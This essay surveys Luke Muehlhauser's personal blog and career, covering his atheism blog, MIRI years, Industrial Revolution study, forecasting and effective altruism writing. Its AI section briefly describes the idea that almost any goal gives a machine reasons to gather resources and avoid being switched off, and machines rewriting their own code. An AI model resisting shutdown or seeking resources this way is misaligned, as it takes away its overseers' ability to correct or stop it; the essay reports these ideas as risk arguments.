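# Luke Muehlhauser's blog: its origins, contents and place in the author's career

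## From Common Sense Atheism to a personal website

Luke Muehlhauser is an American writer who leads grantmaking on artificial intelligence (AI) governance and international policy at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. AI governance covers the laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. He previously directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of machines smarter than people. Since at least 2015 he has also kept a personal blog under his own name, with historical research, short essays, quotations, and lists of music, books and films. He began an earlier blog, Common Sense Atheism, in late 2008. It was about God and ethics, and several habits of the later blog began there.

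Much of Muehlhauser's career has been closely connected to effective altruism. Muehlhauser (2025) uses the philosopher William MacAskill's definition of effective altruism as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and then acting on the findings. "Good" provisionally means everyone's welfare, counted impartially. The definition doesn't specify how much a person should give.

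### Career dates

Accounts of Muehlhauser's years at MIRI differ slightly, but the institute's own announcements resolve most of the differences. The institute, then called the Singularity Institute, hired him as a research fellow on 1 September 2011, according to an interview it published two weeks later (MIRI, 2011). He had already volunteered there for some months as a visiting fellow. In MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012), he dates his appointment as executive director to November 2011, so he was a research fellow for less than three months.

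*A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, which MIRI published on 6 May 2015, gives 1 June as Muehlhauser's first day at GiveWell, a charity evaluator. *June 2015 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2015) gives the same date for Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, starting as director. Muehlhauser had therefore led MIRI for about three and a half years, which he rounded to three. *Luke Muehlhauser*, an unsigned and unfriendly wiki article, dates the end of his tenure to May.

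The staff page *Luke Muehlhauser* at Coefficient Giving, his current employer, lists him as joining that organisation in 2015 and does not mention GiveWell. Both accounts are correct, because Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was still a project inside GiveWell.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Late 2008 | Starts Common Sense Atheism |
| 2011 | Writes dozens of articles for LessWrong; visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute |
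| 1 September 2011 | Becomes a research fellow at the institute |
| November 2011 | Becomes its executive director |
| Early 2013 | The institute changes its name to MIRI |
| 1 June 2015 | Leaves MIRI for a research post at GiveWell, on the Open Philanthropy side |
| After 2015 | Research analyst, then senior research analyst, at Open Philanthropy |
| Present | Managing Director, AI Governance & International Policy, at Coefficient Giving |

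### Common Sense Atheism

Muehlhauser grew up an enthusiastic evangelical Christian. He told MIRI that he lost his faith after learning a few things about the historical Jesus, science and philosophy, and that he was disturbed by how confidently he had believed something so wrong. So he read about how human judgement fails, for example through confirmation bias (noticing mainly the evidence that supports what one already believes), and about the mathematics of revising beliefs correctly.

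Muehlhauser did much of his thinking in public on Common Sense Atheism. He wanted to answer the best arguments for God he could find, and he needed a moral theory that did not depend on God. He wrote long book reviews, compiled bibliographies of academic papers, and interviewed philosophers and Christian apologists for a podcast, *Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot*. Posts often drew more than a hundred comments.

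One recurring subject was William Lane Craig, a Christian philosopher famous for his public debates on the existence of God. *Common Sense Atheism* (2011), a reader's post on the blog Other Side Reflections, summarises Muehlhauser's view that atheists were to blame for losing these debates because they made bad arguments and misunderstood the opposing position, as well as being outclassed as speakers. His advice, "How to Debate William Lane Craig", drew a reply from the Internet Infidels, a secularist group. The reply appears on their blog just before Lowder's *LINK* (2011), a short notice dated 13 October.

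The moral theory was desirism, also called desire utilitarianism. It came from Alonzo Fyfe, with whom Muehlhauser made a second podcast, *Morality in the Real World*. Muehlhauser's own summary survives in *Conflicted atheism* (2011), a post on the Christian blog Triablogue that quotes him at length. According to this summary, most moral talk refers to things that do not exist, such as divine commands or duties that bind people whatever they want. Fyfe redefined moral words so that they stay close to ordinary usage but refer to desires, which do exist.

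Under desirism, a state of affairs has value if and only if someone desires it. The existence of a desire is itself a state of affairs, so people can value desires too. A desire is morally good if it tends to fulfil other desires. A wish to comfort the sick would count as good, for example, since people who have it tend to bring about what others want, and a wish to humiliate people would count as bad. Most moral theories start with acts, whereas desirism starts with motives. It also doesn't include the claim that satisfying a desire is good in itself.

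The phrase "tends to fulfil" is an obvious weakness because it doesn't specify whose desires count or over what period. Muehlhauser conceded that it needed much more explanation. He and Fyfe had begun to provide this in their podcast, but in December 2011 he admitted that he would probably not record any more episodes.

In June 2011, the writer at Other Side Reflections called Muehlhauser "extremely rigorous and thorough" and found it hard to accuse him of any significant bias. Richard Carrier, a historian and atheist writer, later remembered him as "brilliant and balanced" in *How to Be Skeptical of a Technological Singularity*. The recurring complaint was about his choice of subjects. The writer at Other Side Reflections noticed how much time he spent on the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and felt that the blog sometimes drifted into abstract matters far from atheism. The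 wiki article says that a reading series on Yudkowsky "pretty much bored his audience to death". That article is half lampoon and gives no source for the remark, but the complaint from Other Side Reflections is similar, though milder, and came from an admirer.

### The turn to rationality and AI

Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute and written hundreds of essays on how to reason better. LessWrong, a group blog and community for people who want truer beliefs and better decisions, grew out of those essays. Muehlhauser found the site through his interest in rationality and began writing for it. He gained over 10,000 points of "karma", the site's tally of readers' votes, so fast that the institute took notice. He first joined the institute as an intern, and in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* he recalled spending more than a hundred hours on the institute's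 first strategic plan.

A good part of Muehlhauser's work on ethics carried over in his seemingly abrupt move from writing about God to writing about AI. In the 2011 interview he argued that an AI will do exactly what its programming specifies, so a careless goal could be fatal. A very powerful machine told to maximise pleasure, he said, might turn most of Earth's resources into computers, killing everyone in the process, and then run as many small digital minds as possible, each repeating the single most pleasant experience there is. People don't want that, because they also value other things, such as novelty and exploration. Somebody therefore has to say precisely what people value, which is close to what he had been trying to do with Fyfe.

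He handled even the word "ought" in a similar way. He said that "If you want Y, you ought to do X" means only that doing X raises the chance of Y, which is a factual claim. He left open whether all moral claims reduce to factual ones in this way.

On 16 December 2011, weeks into his job as director, Muehlhauser told the readers of Common Sense Atheism to move on as well. In a very short post, "After Atheism", he congratulates them on working out that the universe "runs on physics, not magic", which had taken him more than 20 years, and tells them to go on enjoying their mockery of religion. But he calls critical thinking just the beginning, since there are also mathematical laws of thought, a science of how people depart from them, and experiments on how to do better. He says the same of helping religion to die out, because every few decades people invent a technology that could destroy the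 species. "After atheism comes adulthood", he writes, and he ends with a call for heroes.

He does not say which technology he has in mind, but he almost certainly means machine superintelligence, given his other writing that month. According to the institute's progress report, he wrote six chapters of *Facing the Singularity*, an online introduction to the subject for lay readers, and a LessWrong article titled "So You Want to Save the World".

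Three days after "After Atheism", he more or less gave up desirism. He still thought that something close enough to "desire" existed to support a notion of value, but moral language struck him as so confused that he was tempted to replace it with a new one. Triablogue compared the two posts and mocked him for holding a "moralistic pep rally" on a "rotting foundation".

This is partly right. It is awkward to ask for heroes and warn that the good guys may lose in the same week as doubting the whole moral vocabulary. But the inconsistency is mostly in the wording. People can want humanity to survive without having a theory of moral terms, and the appeal in "After Atheism" rests on little more than that wish.

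### The years in between

As director, Muehlhauser wrote mostly for work. In *Luke Muehlhauser*, an interviewer's write-up from January 2012, Danaylov (2012) sent readers to a site under Muehlhauser's online handle, lukeprog, for his collected work, so he already had a personal website before the present one.

In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), he announced that the institute was ending twelve years spent largely on movement-building. Singularity University had bought the institute's annual conference, and a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, had taken over the rationality training. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits him with making the institute more professional and improving its reputation with donors, and the hostile wiki article agrees, though in ruder words.

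In late 2013, Muehlhauser was using MIRI's blog to publish newsletters, interviews, and an essay on how questions pass from philosophy through mathematics to engineering. His guests included the computer scientist Greg Morrisett on secure systems and the economist Robin Hanson on serious futurism. The interviews had a similar format to his old podcast, but they covered new subjects and he did them for an employer.

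### The new blog begins

The date of the current blog's first post is uncertain. In his farewell of 6 May 2015, Muehlhauser promised to "continue to write about the future of AI on my personal blog", so he had one by then. The earliest post with a firm date, *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2015), came two weeks later and responded to two widely read articles by the blogger Tim Urban.

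Muehlhauser praised the articles, then went through them passage by passage. He corrected small facts, noting that the brain has about 86 billion neurons rather than Urban's 100 billion, and that nobody had yet emulated a flatworm's brain. Urban had also given 2040 as the median year by which scientists thought human-level AI more likely than not. Muehlhauser pointed out that this figure pooled several surveys, including some of people who were mostly not AI scientists, and that the most-cited living AI scientists had given 2050, though he added that the difference was not big. He had corrected fellow atheists in the same way on Common Sense Atheism.

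Muehlhauser was still MIRI's director for another twelve days, and he ends the post by explaining what the institute is trying to do and telling gifted mathematicians and computer scientists that "we're hiring". Nothing in the post separates his opinions from his employer's. He made that distinction later, at the start of his long study *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (Muehlhauser, 2017), where he says that the work does not represent Open Philanthropy's position on anything.

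He also revised his reply to Urban in October 2017. He reworded the paragraph where he had written that most early designs for a general AI probably could not be made safe whatever their goals, and added a dated footnote on how much informed people disagree about this.

*Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (Muehlhauser, 2015) is an early post of a different kind, dated 17 August 2015. It collects answers to individual critics and tags most of them with the points in dispute, such as "timelines" or "malevolence confusion". Nine of the entries are Muehlhauser's own, among them replies to the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun. He kept adding to the page, so it no longer shows what he had written by that August.

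Muehlhauser was strict about what belonged on the list. He rejected a commenter's suggestion of an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander because it answered a general type of objection rather than a specific critic. Another commenter thought an index by argument would be more useful than one by author, which is a fair point for readers who have a question in mind rather than an author.

### Layout and size

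The design is plain, with posts in reverse chronological order and a category under each. The menu links to three categories, Lists, Quotes and Musings, but not to a fourth, News. Other links lead to an "About" page and his other writings. Below them are the permanent pages: guides to modern classical music and modern art jazz, favourite films since 2009, animal consciousness, the Industrial Revolution, and recommended readings. These pages cover both work and leisure. His employer lists animal consciousness among the topics he has investigated, and the Industrial Revolution study grew out of another of those topics. A copy of the site from 2026 has the same links.

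In an earlier copy Muehlhauser has twenty posts on the front page, from 1 October 2021 to 18 May 2025.

| Category | Posts |
|---|---|
| Lists | 17 |
| Musings | 2 |
| News | 1 |
| Quotes | 0 |

Fifteen of the seventeen lists are "media diets", his quarterly lists of the music and other works he had most enjoyed. The two musings are an essay on effective altruism and a tip on finding classical recordings with an AI search tool. The one news item is his statement on leaving the board of the AI company Anthropic. Reader comments were common under the posts of 2015, but only one of these twenty posts has a link inviting them.

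The front page was the first of 18 index pages and listed twenty posts. If every other page except the last was the same length, the first 17 held 340 posts and the last held between 1 and 20, for an estimated total of 341 to 360 at the time of that copy. This doesn't include anything he has posted since 18 May 2025.

Apart from the twenty recent posts, some 321 to 340 remain, all from before October 2021. If the blog began in May 2015, Muehlhauser averaged about 50 posts a year before October 2021 and has averaged five or six a year since. An earlier start would lower the first figure, but even two more years would leave it near 40. He slowed down a great deal, and what he kept posting was mainly the quarterly list, so the front page is a poor guide to the older blog. A visitor in 2025 would have taken it for a music diary, since all but three of the posts there were lists.

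## Historical research: the Industrial Revolution study

The blog's main piece of historical research, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, compares human well-being before and after industrialisation over three thousand years. Muehlhauser also wrote a shorter companion post, "Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory". He calls himself an amateur in quantitative macrohistory, which is the study of very long periods of history using numerical series such as income or life expectancy.

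### Why it went on a personal site

The study grew out of Muehlhauser's research job at Open Philanthropy. A funder that wants to do as much good as possible can ask which developments might change civilisation most, and whether it could use money to nudge them in a good direction. Muehlhauser's example is the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for work on better farming methods that led to the Green Revolution. Some people credit the Green Revolution with saving over a billion people from starvation. Future developments might matter even more. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's managing director, had defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser wanted to know how large a change the industrial revolution had been.

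Muehlhauser then got fascinated and spent a lot of his own time on parts of the project. In a note at the top of the page, he explains that vetting and editing it for Open Philanthropy's website would have taken "more work than it's worth", so he and his colleagues decided he should post it on his own site.

Open Philanthropy, rather than the blog, published his report on consciousness and moral patienthood that same year, though the blog's menu links to the subject. In the report, Muehlhauser asked which kinds of beings deserve moral concern and examined one criterion, whether a being has subjective experience. No existing theory of consciousness satisfied him, so he surveyed many kinds of evidence, including animal behaviour and brain anatomy. He tentatively concluded that mammals, birds and fishes are more likely than not to be conscious and that insects are unlikely to be.

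Open Philanthropy published that report even though he calls it "unusually personal" and warns that it does not necessarily reflect the organisation's judgements, so personal opinion alone can't explain why the history study stayed off its site. More likely, the study was less useful to the organisation. Open Philanthropy needed a view on fish and chickens to decide how much to value grants for their welfare, but had less need for carefully checked historical figures such as the death toll of the Plague of Justinian.

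### Choosing the measures

Muehlhauser first listed the aspects of well-being that seemed most fundamental to him: health, economic well-being, relationships, the power to live as one wants, and how people feel about their lives. He then looked for a measure of each with scholarly estimates of the world average going back to about 1000 BCE. He charted each measure up to 2000 and compared the changes before 1760 with those after 1800.

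Few measures met the requirement, and he relaxed it for some of the six he chose.

| Measure | Area covered | Basis of the line before about 1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | World | A slowly rising line between 25 and 30 years, to represent historians' general view |
| GDP per person | World | Estimates by the economist Brad DeLong |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | World | An assumed line; the data start in 1820 |
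| Energy capture | Leading regions of West and East | Estimates by the historian Ian Morris |
| War-making capacity | Leading regions of West and East | Estimates by Morris |
| Share of people living in a democracy | World | Zero; the data start in 1800 |

Energy capture is the energy a person uses each day in food, fuel and raw materials. War-making capacity is Morris's score for a society's destructive power, which includes how many fighters it has, the range and force of their weapons, and how quickly it can move and supply them. Muehlhauser uses this score only as a stand-in for technology, since it would be an odd measure of well-being. He argues that a society that can fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly people and goods that far, and that historians have unusually good records of war.

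He found no usable long-run data series for happiness, life satisfaction, trust or other aspects of social life. Researchers can infer height from old bones, but he could not estimate the world average height confidently enough. He treated education mainly as a means to other goods.

Muehlhauser most regretted omitting slavery. He thought the share of people not enslaved might be the best measure of political freedom, and tried to construct it. He planned to collect every scholarly estimate he could find, fill each gap with the figure for the most similar time and place, and show the result to experts. He collected many estimates but did not come close to finishing.

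### The size of the change

Global average life expectancy may have changed by about 5 years in total before industrialisation. Its highest level after industrialisation, in 2000, was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak, a change about seven times as large.

The contrast is greater for income. DeLong estimates that world GDP per person stayed between about 90 and 200 dollars from ancient times to 1800, in 1990 prices adjusted for differences in the cost of living. By 2000 it had risen to 6,539 dollars, an increase about 58 times the width of the earlier range.

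That ratio is so large partly because it compares dollar amounts, while economies grow by percentages. Going from 90 to 200 dollars takes a little over one doubling, and going from 200 to 6,539 takes five. Counted in doublings, the change after 1800 was between four and five times the whole earlier range, which is much less than 58 times but still huge for two centuries.

The blog post *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?* (2017) raises the related worry that any exponential curve looks flat for most of its length and then seems to explode, at a point that depends on the scale of the chart. The post also reports that some commenters had checked the numbers and found growth faster than exponential, meaning the growth rate itself had risen. On 16 September 2017, Muehlhauser added a note to his companion post saying the jump still appeared on a logarithmic scale, where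 steady percentage growth makes a straight line. He credited a reader with the chart.

This answers the worry about scale, but leaves open whether the Industrial Revolution broke with the past or was a late stage in a very long acceleration. *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?*, by the research group AI Impacts, mentions a "very crude" analysis that compares the size of the world economy with the time it took to double. In that analysis, the revolution falls almost exactly on the trend. AI Impacts says it has no considered view on the question.

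Muehlhauser draws a lesson for philanthropy from these magnitudes. A universal cure for cancer would add an estimated 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States, about a thirteenth of the 36-year gain. He thinks AI that could do most human work, or preventing a large nuclear war, would very probably matter vastly more. The history gives only limited support for this, because it shows that a change on that scale has happened once, but not how much AI would change. He admits that nobody has precise estimates.

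### The first speculation: "Everything was awful"

In the companion post, Muehlhauser summarizes recorded history in one sentence: "Everything was awful for a very long time, and then the industrial revolution happened." He contrasts this with the history books he read at school, which focused on the effects of writing, cavalry, the fall of Rome and the Black Death. He suggests that each chapter could have ended by saying that human well-being stayed roughly the same by every available measure.

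But much of that sameness comes from the way he drew the chart. Before 1800 the lines for life expectancy, poverty and democracy are his own assumptions, so they could hardly have shown a rise or fall. He finds it notable that all six measures "run together" when they might have varied independently, but this means very little for the centuries before 1800. In *Has Life Gotten Better?*, Karnofsky rightly warns about a similar chart of his own that a line without wiggles means specific data are missing, not that life stayed constant.

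The news site Vox covered the study in 2018, and the blog post *When you see human history, in a single graph* (2018) quoted an extract and called the article "straightforward but startling". The coverage also drew the harshest criticism, in a Twitter thread by CarwilBJ (*CarwilBJ's Twitter Archive*). CarwilBJ complained that several of the series project conditions around 1800 back to the beginning of time. CarwilBJ also argued that inflation-adjusted dollars are no guide to poverty many centuries ago, and that a score of zero for democracy ignores both stateless societies and peoples such as the Iroquois.

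Muehlhauser had already conceded that the zero was "somewhat inaccurate", but he was confident that the trend would look much the same if the compilers of the data had scored earlier regimes too. This doesn't really answer the objection, since people who lived outside states had no regime to score. According to a history of ancient slavery that he quotes in the same study, such people were still a significant part of humanity between 1200 BCE and 900 CE.

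The ancient income figures are also weak. *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), a blog post from before the study, notes that serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three. It also questions whether anyone can calculate GDP for preindustrial societies, given that Nigeria's GDP rose by 89% in a year after a change of method. If DeLong's figure for 1800 were three times too low, income would still have grown elevenfold by 2000. The first speculation could therefore still hold, but errors of that size would make the smaller rises and falls before 1800 unreliable. Nobody can be sure, for example, that income fell between 1000 and 1300, though the companion post says that the fall "probably felt pretty awful" at the time.

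The flat lines have some independent support. In *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, Karnofsky looked at measures that Muehlhauser had not charted and found that child mortality seems flat from about 400 BCE and height in Europe from about the year 0. He found little on life expectancy between the start of farming and the eighteenth century. Karnofsky was a colleague of Muehlhauser's and thanks him for comments on a draft of the essay series, so his support is not fully independent. His findings still make a long stagnation in health more believable than an assumed line does.

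"Awful" is harder to defend than "flat", because Muehlhauser had no measure of how people felt. He says this may be the most important part of well-being, and he is unsure it improved as dramatically as the rest. People get used to their circumstances, and perhaps people in the past had too. But people living in similar material conditions today report much lower well-being than most people do.

The summary also depends on starting in 1000 BCE, long after farming began. Muehlhauser calls the agricultural revolution the best rival to the industrial one but sets it aside for lack of data. Karnofsky thinks life probably got worse with farming. Matthew Yglesias, who uses Muehlhauser's chart in *Human history in the very long run* (2021), agrees. He argues that farming fed more people but made them work harder, and that stored grain was easy for bandits and rulers to take. If so, the poor living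 conditions at the start of the chart partly resulted from an earlier technological revolution.

### Averages, dates and causes

A world average also cannot show who gained or when. In 1840, life expectancy in Manchester, the leading factory town, was about 20 years lower than in rural Surrey, according to the University of Leeds' *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?*. That gap within one country is four times as large as the whole change Muehlhauser allows for the world before industrialisation.

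The gains came much later for most of the world. DeLong puts income in 1900 at only 679 dollars, so more than nine-tenths of the rise after 1800 happened in the twentieth century. Yglesias sees no real sign of sustained global progress until the second half of that century. Muehlhauser suggests that industry took time to spread and that even in Britain it took decades to improve most people's lives.

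Muehlhauser left animals out of the study for simplicity, in the same year that he wrote at length about which animals might be conscious. Including them could change the result a great deal. Karnofsky concludes in *Has life gotten better?* that the industrial era made life better for humans but not for animals.

Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that the Industrial Revolution caused the change, but calls this assumption "quite plausibly wrong". Later work gives some reason for his caution. *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025) estimates that English productivity was already growing by about 2% a decade between 1600 and 1800, or nearly 50% over the two centuries, before speeding up to 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. Crawford (2022) likewise argues that the revolution was part of wider and longer trends, and that accounts centred on steam and coal are too narrow.

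In *The False Calm Before Steam*, DeLong disputes the idea that nothing happened before 1800. He is responding to the economics writer Steven Landsburg, but his argument also applies to Muehlhauser. Better techniques allowed more people to survive, and the larger population used up the gains, so average income hardly changed. DeLong therefore multiplies average income by the square root of population to get a rough index of technology. The index rises nearly fivefold, from 0.147 in 1000 BCE to 0.71 in 1770, and reaches 27.1 in 2024. He dates the main turning point to 1870.

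DeLong calls these numbers guesses and has no firm reason for choosing the square root. But the general point is sound, and it fits a footnote Muehlhauser added in September 2017 to say that important progress did happen before the Industrial Revolution. An average person in 1700 may have lived little better than one in Roman times, even though people had learned a great deal in between.

### The second speculation: productivity and freedom

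Muehlhauser's second speculation is about what made the difference to human well-being. He suspects that, with complete data, a factor analysis would identify productivity as the main factor and political freedom as the second, but he did not run one. Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a few underlying variables behind many measured ones.

Muehlhauser's argument for productivity is that technology, energy and wealth reinforce each other and generally improve health as well. That is plausible, but his choice of measures makes the result hard to avoid. GDP and poverty both concern income. Energy capture overlaps with GDP, as he notes, and comes from the same index by Morris as war-making capacity. Four of the six measures therefore concern wealth or productive power.

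CarwilBJ aptly called energy and war-making "essentially the Industrial Revolution's metrics for itself". (The thread's claim that the war score uses a unit of energy is wrong.) If extra energy counts as well-being by definition, the chart can't show whether it made anyone's life better. CarwilBJ also wrote that, according to anthropologists, the extra energy that came with farming made life worse. Muehlhauser later added a paragraph to the companion post admitting that happiness or a sense of community might turn out to be major factors if anyone had the data.

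The democracy line rises along with all the others, so the case for treating freedom as a separate factor depends on slavery. In the companion post, Muehlhauser guesses that the enslaved share of humanity rose until about 500 CE, held steady or fell a little until 1500, rose sharply with the international slave trade, and then collapsed as abolition spread.

The study itself is less settled on slavery. Muehlhauser first thought that slavery had followed the other trends, because a chart of countries abolishing it turns upward around 1775. He moved the turning point back by centuries after reading that serfdom had replaced slavery in much of medieval Europe. He then moved it forward again after reading that slavery had flourished in the Islamic world during the same period, and that most abolition elsewhere followed pressure from Britain in the nineteenth century. He ran out of time to decide.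 If slavery did decline when everything else improved, there is much less reason to treat freedom as a separate factor. Karnofsky, who refers readers to Muehlhauser on this point, found no clear pattern of rising or falling slavery before the industrial era.

### The third speculation: 15% of humanity

Muehlhauser's last speculation is hopeful. He thinks it would take the deaths of perhaps 15% or more of the world's population to knock civilisation off its present upward path.

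He reached that figure by listing the deadliest events in recorded history that lasted 30 years or less. Wikipedia was little help. Its article on the Black Death gave a toll of up to 200 million, and every academic citation he could trace for that number led back to a 1988 *National Geographic* article, which had added up three separate pandemics and gave no source. For wars and atrocities, he started with a book by Matthew White and checked its reasoning and main sources. For pandemics, he made his own estimates.

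The Black Death killed the largest share of the world's population, about 9.7%, followed by Genghis Khan's conquests at 9.5%. The Second World War killed more people than either, but only 2.9% of a much larger population. None of these events seems to have changed the long-run trends. The highest share since industrialisation was 4.1%, for the First World War and the 1918 flu combined. Muehlhauser multiplied this by four, "somewhat arbitrarily", and rounded the result down to 15%, or about 1.1 billion people when he was writing.

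The estimates are very uncertain even before the multiplication. For the Black Death, Muehlhauser took a middle value between 21 million and 68 million deaths. The upper figure would be about 17.5% of humanity, which is above his threshold. For the flu, he chose 60 million deaths from a range of roughly 49 to 100 million. Across that range, the threshold would vary from 14% to 25%.

The larger problem is that Muehlhauser uses the number differently in the two texts. In the study, he would "start to seriously worry" at a 15% loss of population, and he adds that a smaller loss, or a global dictatorship that killed far fewer people, might be enough. In the companion post, he treats 15% as roughly the share that a catastrophe would need to kill. This gives him slight comfort about a biological disaster with 100 million deaths, which he puts at under 1% of the population, though by his own figures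 it is about 1.4%.

The study's version is easier to defend. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who compares humanity to a sapling tended by someone with very little experience of saplings. If that person cut off 40% of the branches and the tree lived, they still could not be confident that it would grow as tall as before. Muehlhauser wrote that it would not take much study or debate to make him abandon the companion post's version.

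## Essays and statements on AI, forecasting and philosophy

Muehlhauser did most of his writing about AI, much of it guesses about the future, for employers or on forums. His blog includes two 2015 posts responding to other people's arguments about AI, an explainer on forecasting, an essay on effective altruism, and a short statement about a resignation.

### Machine superintelligence in 2015

Muehlhauser mostly agreed with Tim Urban's articles on superintelligence, but many of his corrections in May 2015 made the technology look harder or further away. His own predictions have had mixed results. He said computers would soon beat people at the board game Go, and ten months later DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. He also expected machine translation to stay below the standard of a mid-level human translator for at least ten more years. That was probably too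 cautious, at least for widely used languages, because large language models reached about that standard on most ordinary text within the ten years.

Muehlhauser doubted that artificial neural networks were a good example of the brain-inspired insights needed for human-level AI, since they copy the brain only in the most basic sense. That description is still fair, but today's leading models are all neural networks, and most of what they do has not required a closer copy. He was more accurate in 2015, when most programs, such as Apple's Siri, followed long lists of rules, in expecting that more autonomous systems would need goals because nobody can write a rule for every situation. People now routinely give AI agents a task and leave them to plan the steps.

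The greatest change since then concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself better at improving itself. Urban thought many organisations were working on it, but Muehlhauser replied that "almost nobody" was, because it was too far beyond what anyone could do. Fortune's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports a former Anthropic researcher's claim that the AI labs are racing towards self-improving AI. Muehlhauser had expected human engineers to do most of the work until shortly before AI reached human level, and self-improvement to take over from there. Whether he was right about that order depends on how close current systems are to human level.

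Muehlhauser also thought Urban had made the people who worried about AI sound too calm. He wrote that many of them were roughly 65% to 85% confident that superintelligence would lead to human extinction. A more hopeful researcher he knew put the chance of a really good outcome at about 65%, but still thought the other 35% justified paying hundreds of scientists to look for solutions decades ahead. Muehlhauser named nobody and cited no survey, so these figures at best describe the views of people he knew.

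He explained the pessimism with a story about Bruce, a security expert who must make Microsoft Windows impossible to hack within three years or the Earth will be destroyed. Bruce says it can't be done, because Microsoft designed Windows to be cheap, flexible and easy to use, and nobody can add perfect security at the end. He succeeds only because other teams have already spent decades working on a system designed for security from the start. MIRI hoped to do for AI what those teams had done.

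AI companies have since done roughly what Bruce said wouldn't work. They build very capable models first, then make them safer with further training, filters and monitoring. This hasn't caused a catastrophe, but the story was about machines that rewrite their own code on the way to superintelligence, so nobody knows yet whether the analogy holds. In the footnote he added in 2017, Muehlhauser called his own models of the problem "pretty pessimistic" but said he gave substantial weight to the views of more optimistic people, some of whom had thought about it longer and harder.

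In August 2015 Muehlhauser posted a list of replies to critics, which gives an idea of what people were arguing about. It covers only criticism published after September 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out. Six of Muehlhauser's own nine replies are tagged "timelines", for disputes about how soon advanced AI might arrive. Three are tagged "malevolence confusion", for the mistaken idea that AI is dangerous only if it hates people. Two are tagged "convergent instrumental goals", for the idea that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Of the critics' arguments, the claim that advanced AI is too distant to worry about has lost the most plausibility since then.

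### Forecasting

Muehlhauser argued about how to reason under uncertainty long before he wrote about forecasting on the blog. In January 2012 he debated the subject on LessWrong with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, he defends "technical rationality", his name for following the laws of logic, probability and decision theory while allowing for the ways human brains depart from them.

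Goertzel objected that technical rationality had no practical track record and that the mathematical arguments for probability theory assume too much. One of these arguments requires that every way of reaching a conclusion give the same estimate of its probability, which only a mind with unlimited computing power could achieve. Muehlhauser answered that limited minds can still approximate the ideal, and that science had worked better than faith because it came closer to that ideal. Goertzel thought this a naive account of why science succeeded.

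Nine years later, Muehlhauser had a better answer to the complaint about track records. *Superforecasting in a nutshell* (Muehlhauser, 2021), dated 22 February, explains how to get reliable forecasts without a large dataset, for example on whether China will invade Taiwan in the next decade. An organisation first has to measure how accurate its forecasters are, which most never do. It then picks out those who stay far ahead of the rest for several years, say the top 0.1%, because several good years in a row are much less likely to be luck than one. Finally, it puts its questions to these "superforecasters" and combines their answers.

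The evidence comes from a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Forecasters made over a million predictions on more than 500 geopolitical questions, and the organisers included several randomised controlled trials. The superforecasting method was far more accurate than a typical forecaster. It was also well calibrated, meaning that events given a 20% chance happened about 20% of the time. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, had already reviewed the research in more detail and also thought it important evidence on how to predict well.

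Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. If it rains on one day in five, a forecaster who says "20%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Good forecasters also need "resolution", which means giving high odds to things that happen and low odds to things that don't. Muehlhauser admits that nobody knows how well superforecasting works over long periods. He suspects that long-range forecasts could be well calibrated even if their resolution is poor, which would seriously limit the method's usefulness for forecasting AI.

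In March 2022, he removed a claim that the method was 30% better than intelligence analysts, calling the issue "complicated". But the post still says the superforecasters "out-predicted" those analysts, so the correction is incomplete. The tournament also doesn't settle his argument with Goertzel, because the method selects people by their results and would work just as well if they reached their answers in a way unrelated to probability theory.

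Muehlhauser was disappointed that the intelligence community had paid for this research and then mostly ignored it. In his experience, very few people there had heard of superforecasting, and he mentions that John Brennan, CIA director until 2017, didn't recognise the project's name when an interviewer asked about it. He advises small organisations to hire proven forecasters from outside and suggests Good Judgment, Hypermind and Metaculus. All three also answer conditional questions, such as how likely an outcome is under each decision a client might make.

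### "Effective altruism as I see it"

*Effective altruism as I see it* (Muehlhauser, 2022), posted on 6 June, describes what he aims for as an altruist. He has resources to spare and sets some aside as a budget for helping others. He wants that budget to benefit people in ways they would themselves count as benefits. This is close to the view he held in his desirism years, that things have value because someone desires them.

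He then chooses among the many ways to help by asking which would, on the evidence, most increase everyone's welfare, counted impartially. His main example compares one bone marrow transplant with malaria prevention, which could save about 220 lives for the same money. GiveWell's estimates for malaria charities have been around $5,000 per life saved, so 220 lives would cost about $1.1 million, roughly what US hospitals bill for a transplant from a donor. Even if malaria prevention were a tenth as effective, it would still save about 22 lives for the price of one transplant.

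This is a persuasive argument for comparing options before giving, but the comparison is unusually easy because both options save human lives and researchers have studied both. Muehlhauser's own grants are for AI governance, where nobody can count the lives saved, so the evidence test is much harder to apply.

Muehlhauser does not tell people in the essay to spend even their whole budget for others in this way. He calls effective altruism a project that "some people are excited about but most people aren't". Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, mentioned his post on the podcast Clearer Thinking when she separated the intellectual question of how to do the most good from the personal decision of how much to give.

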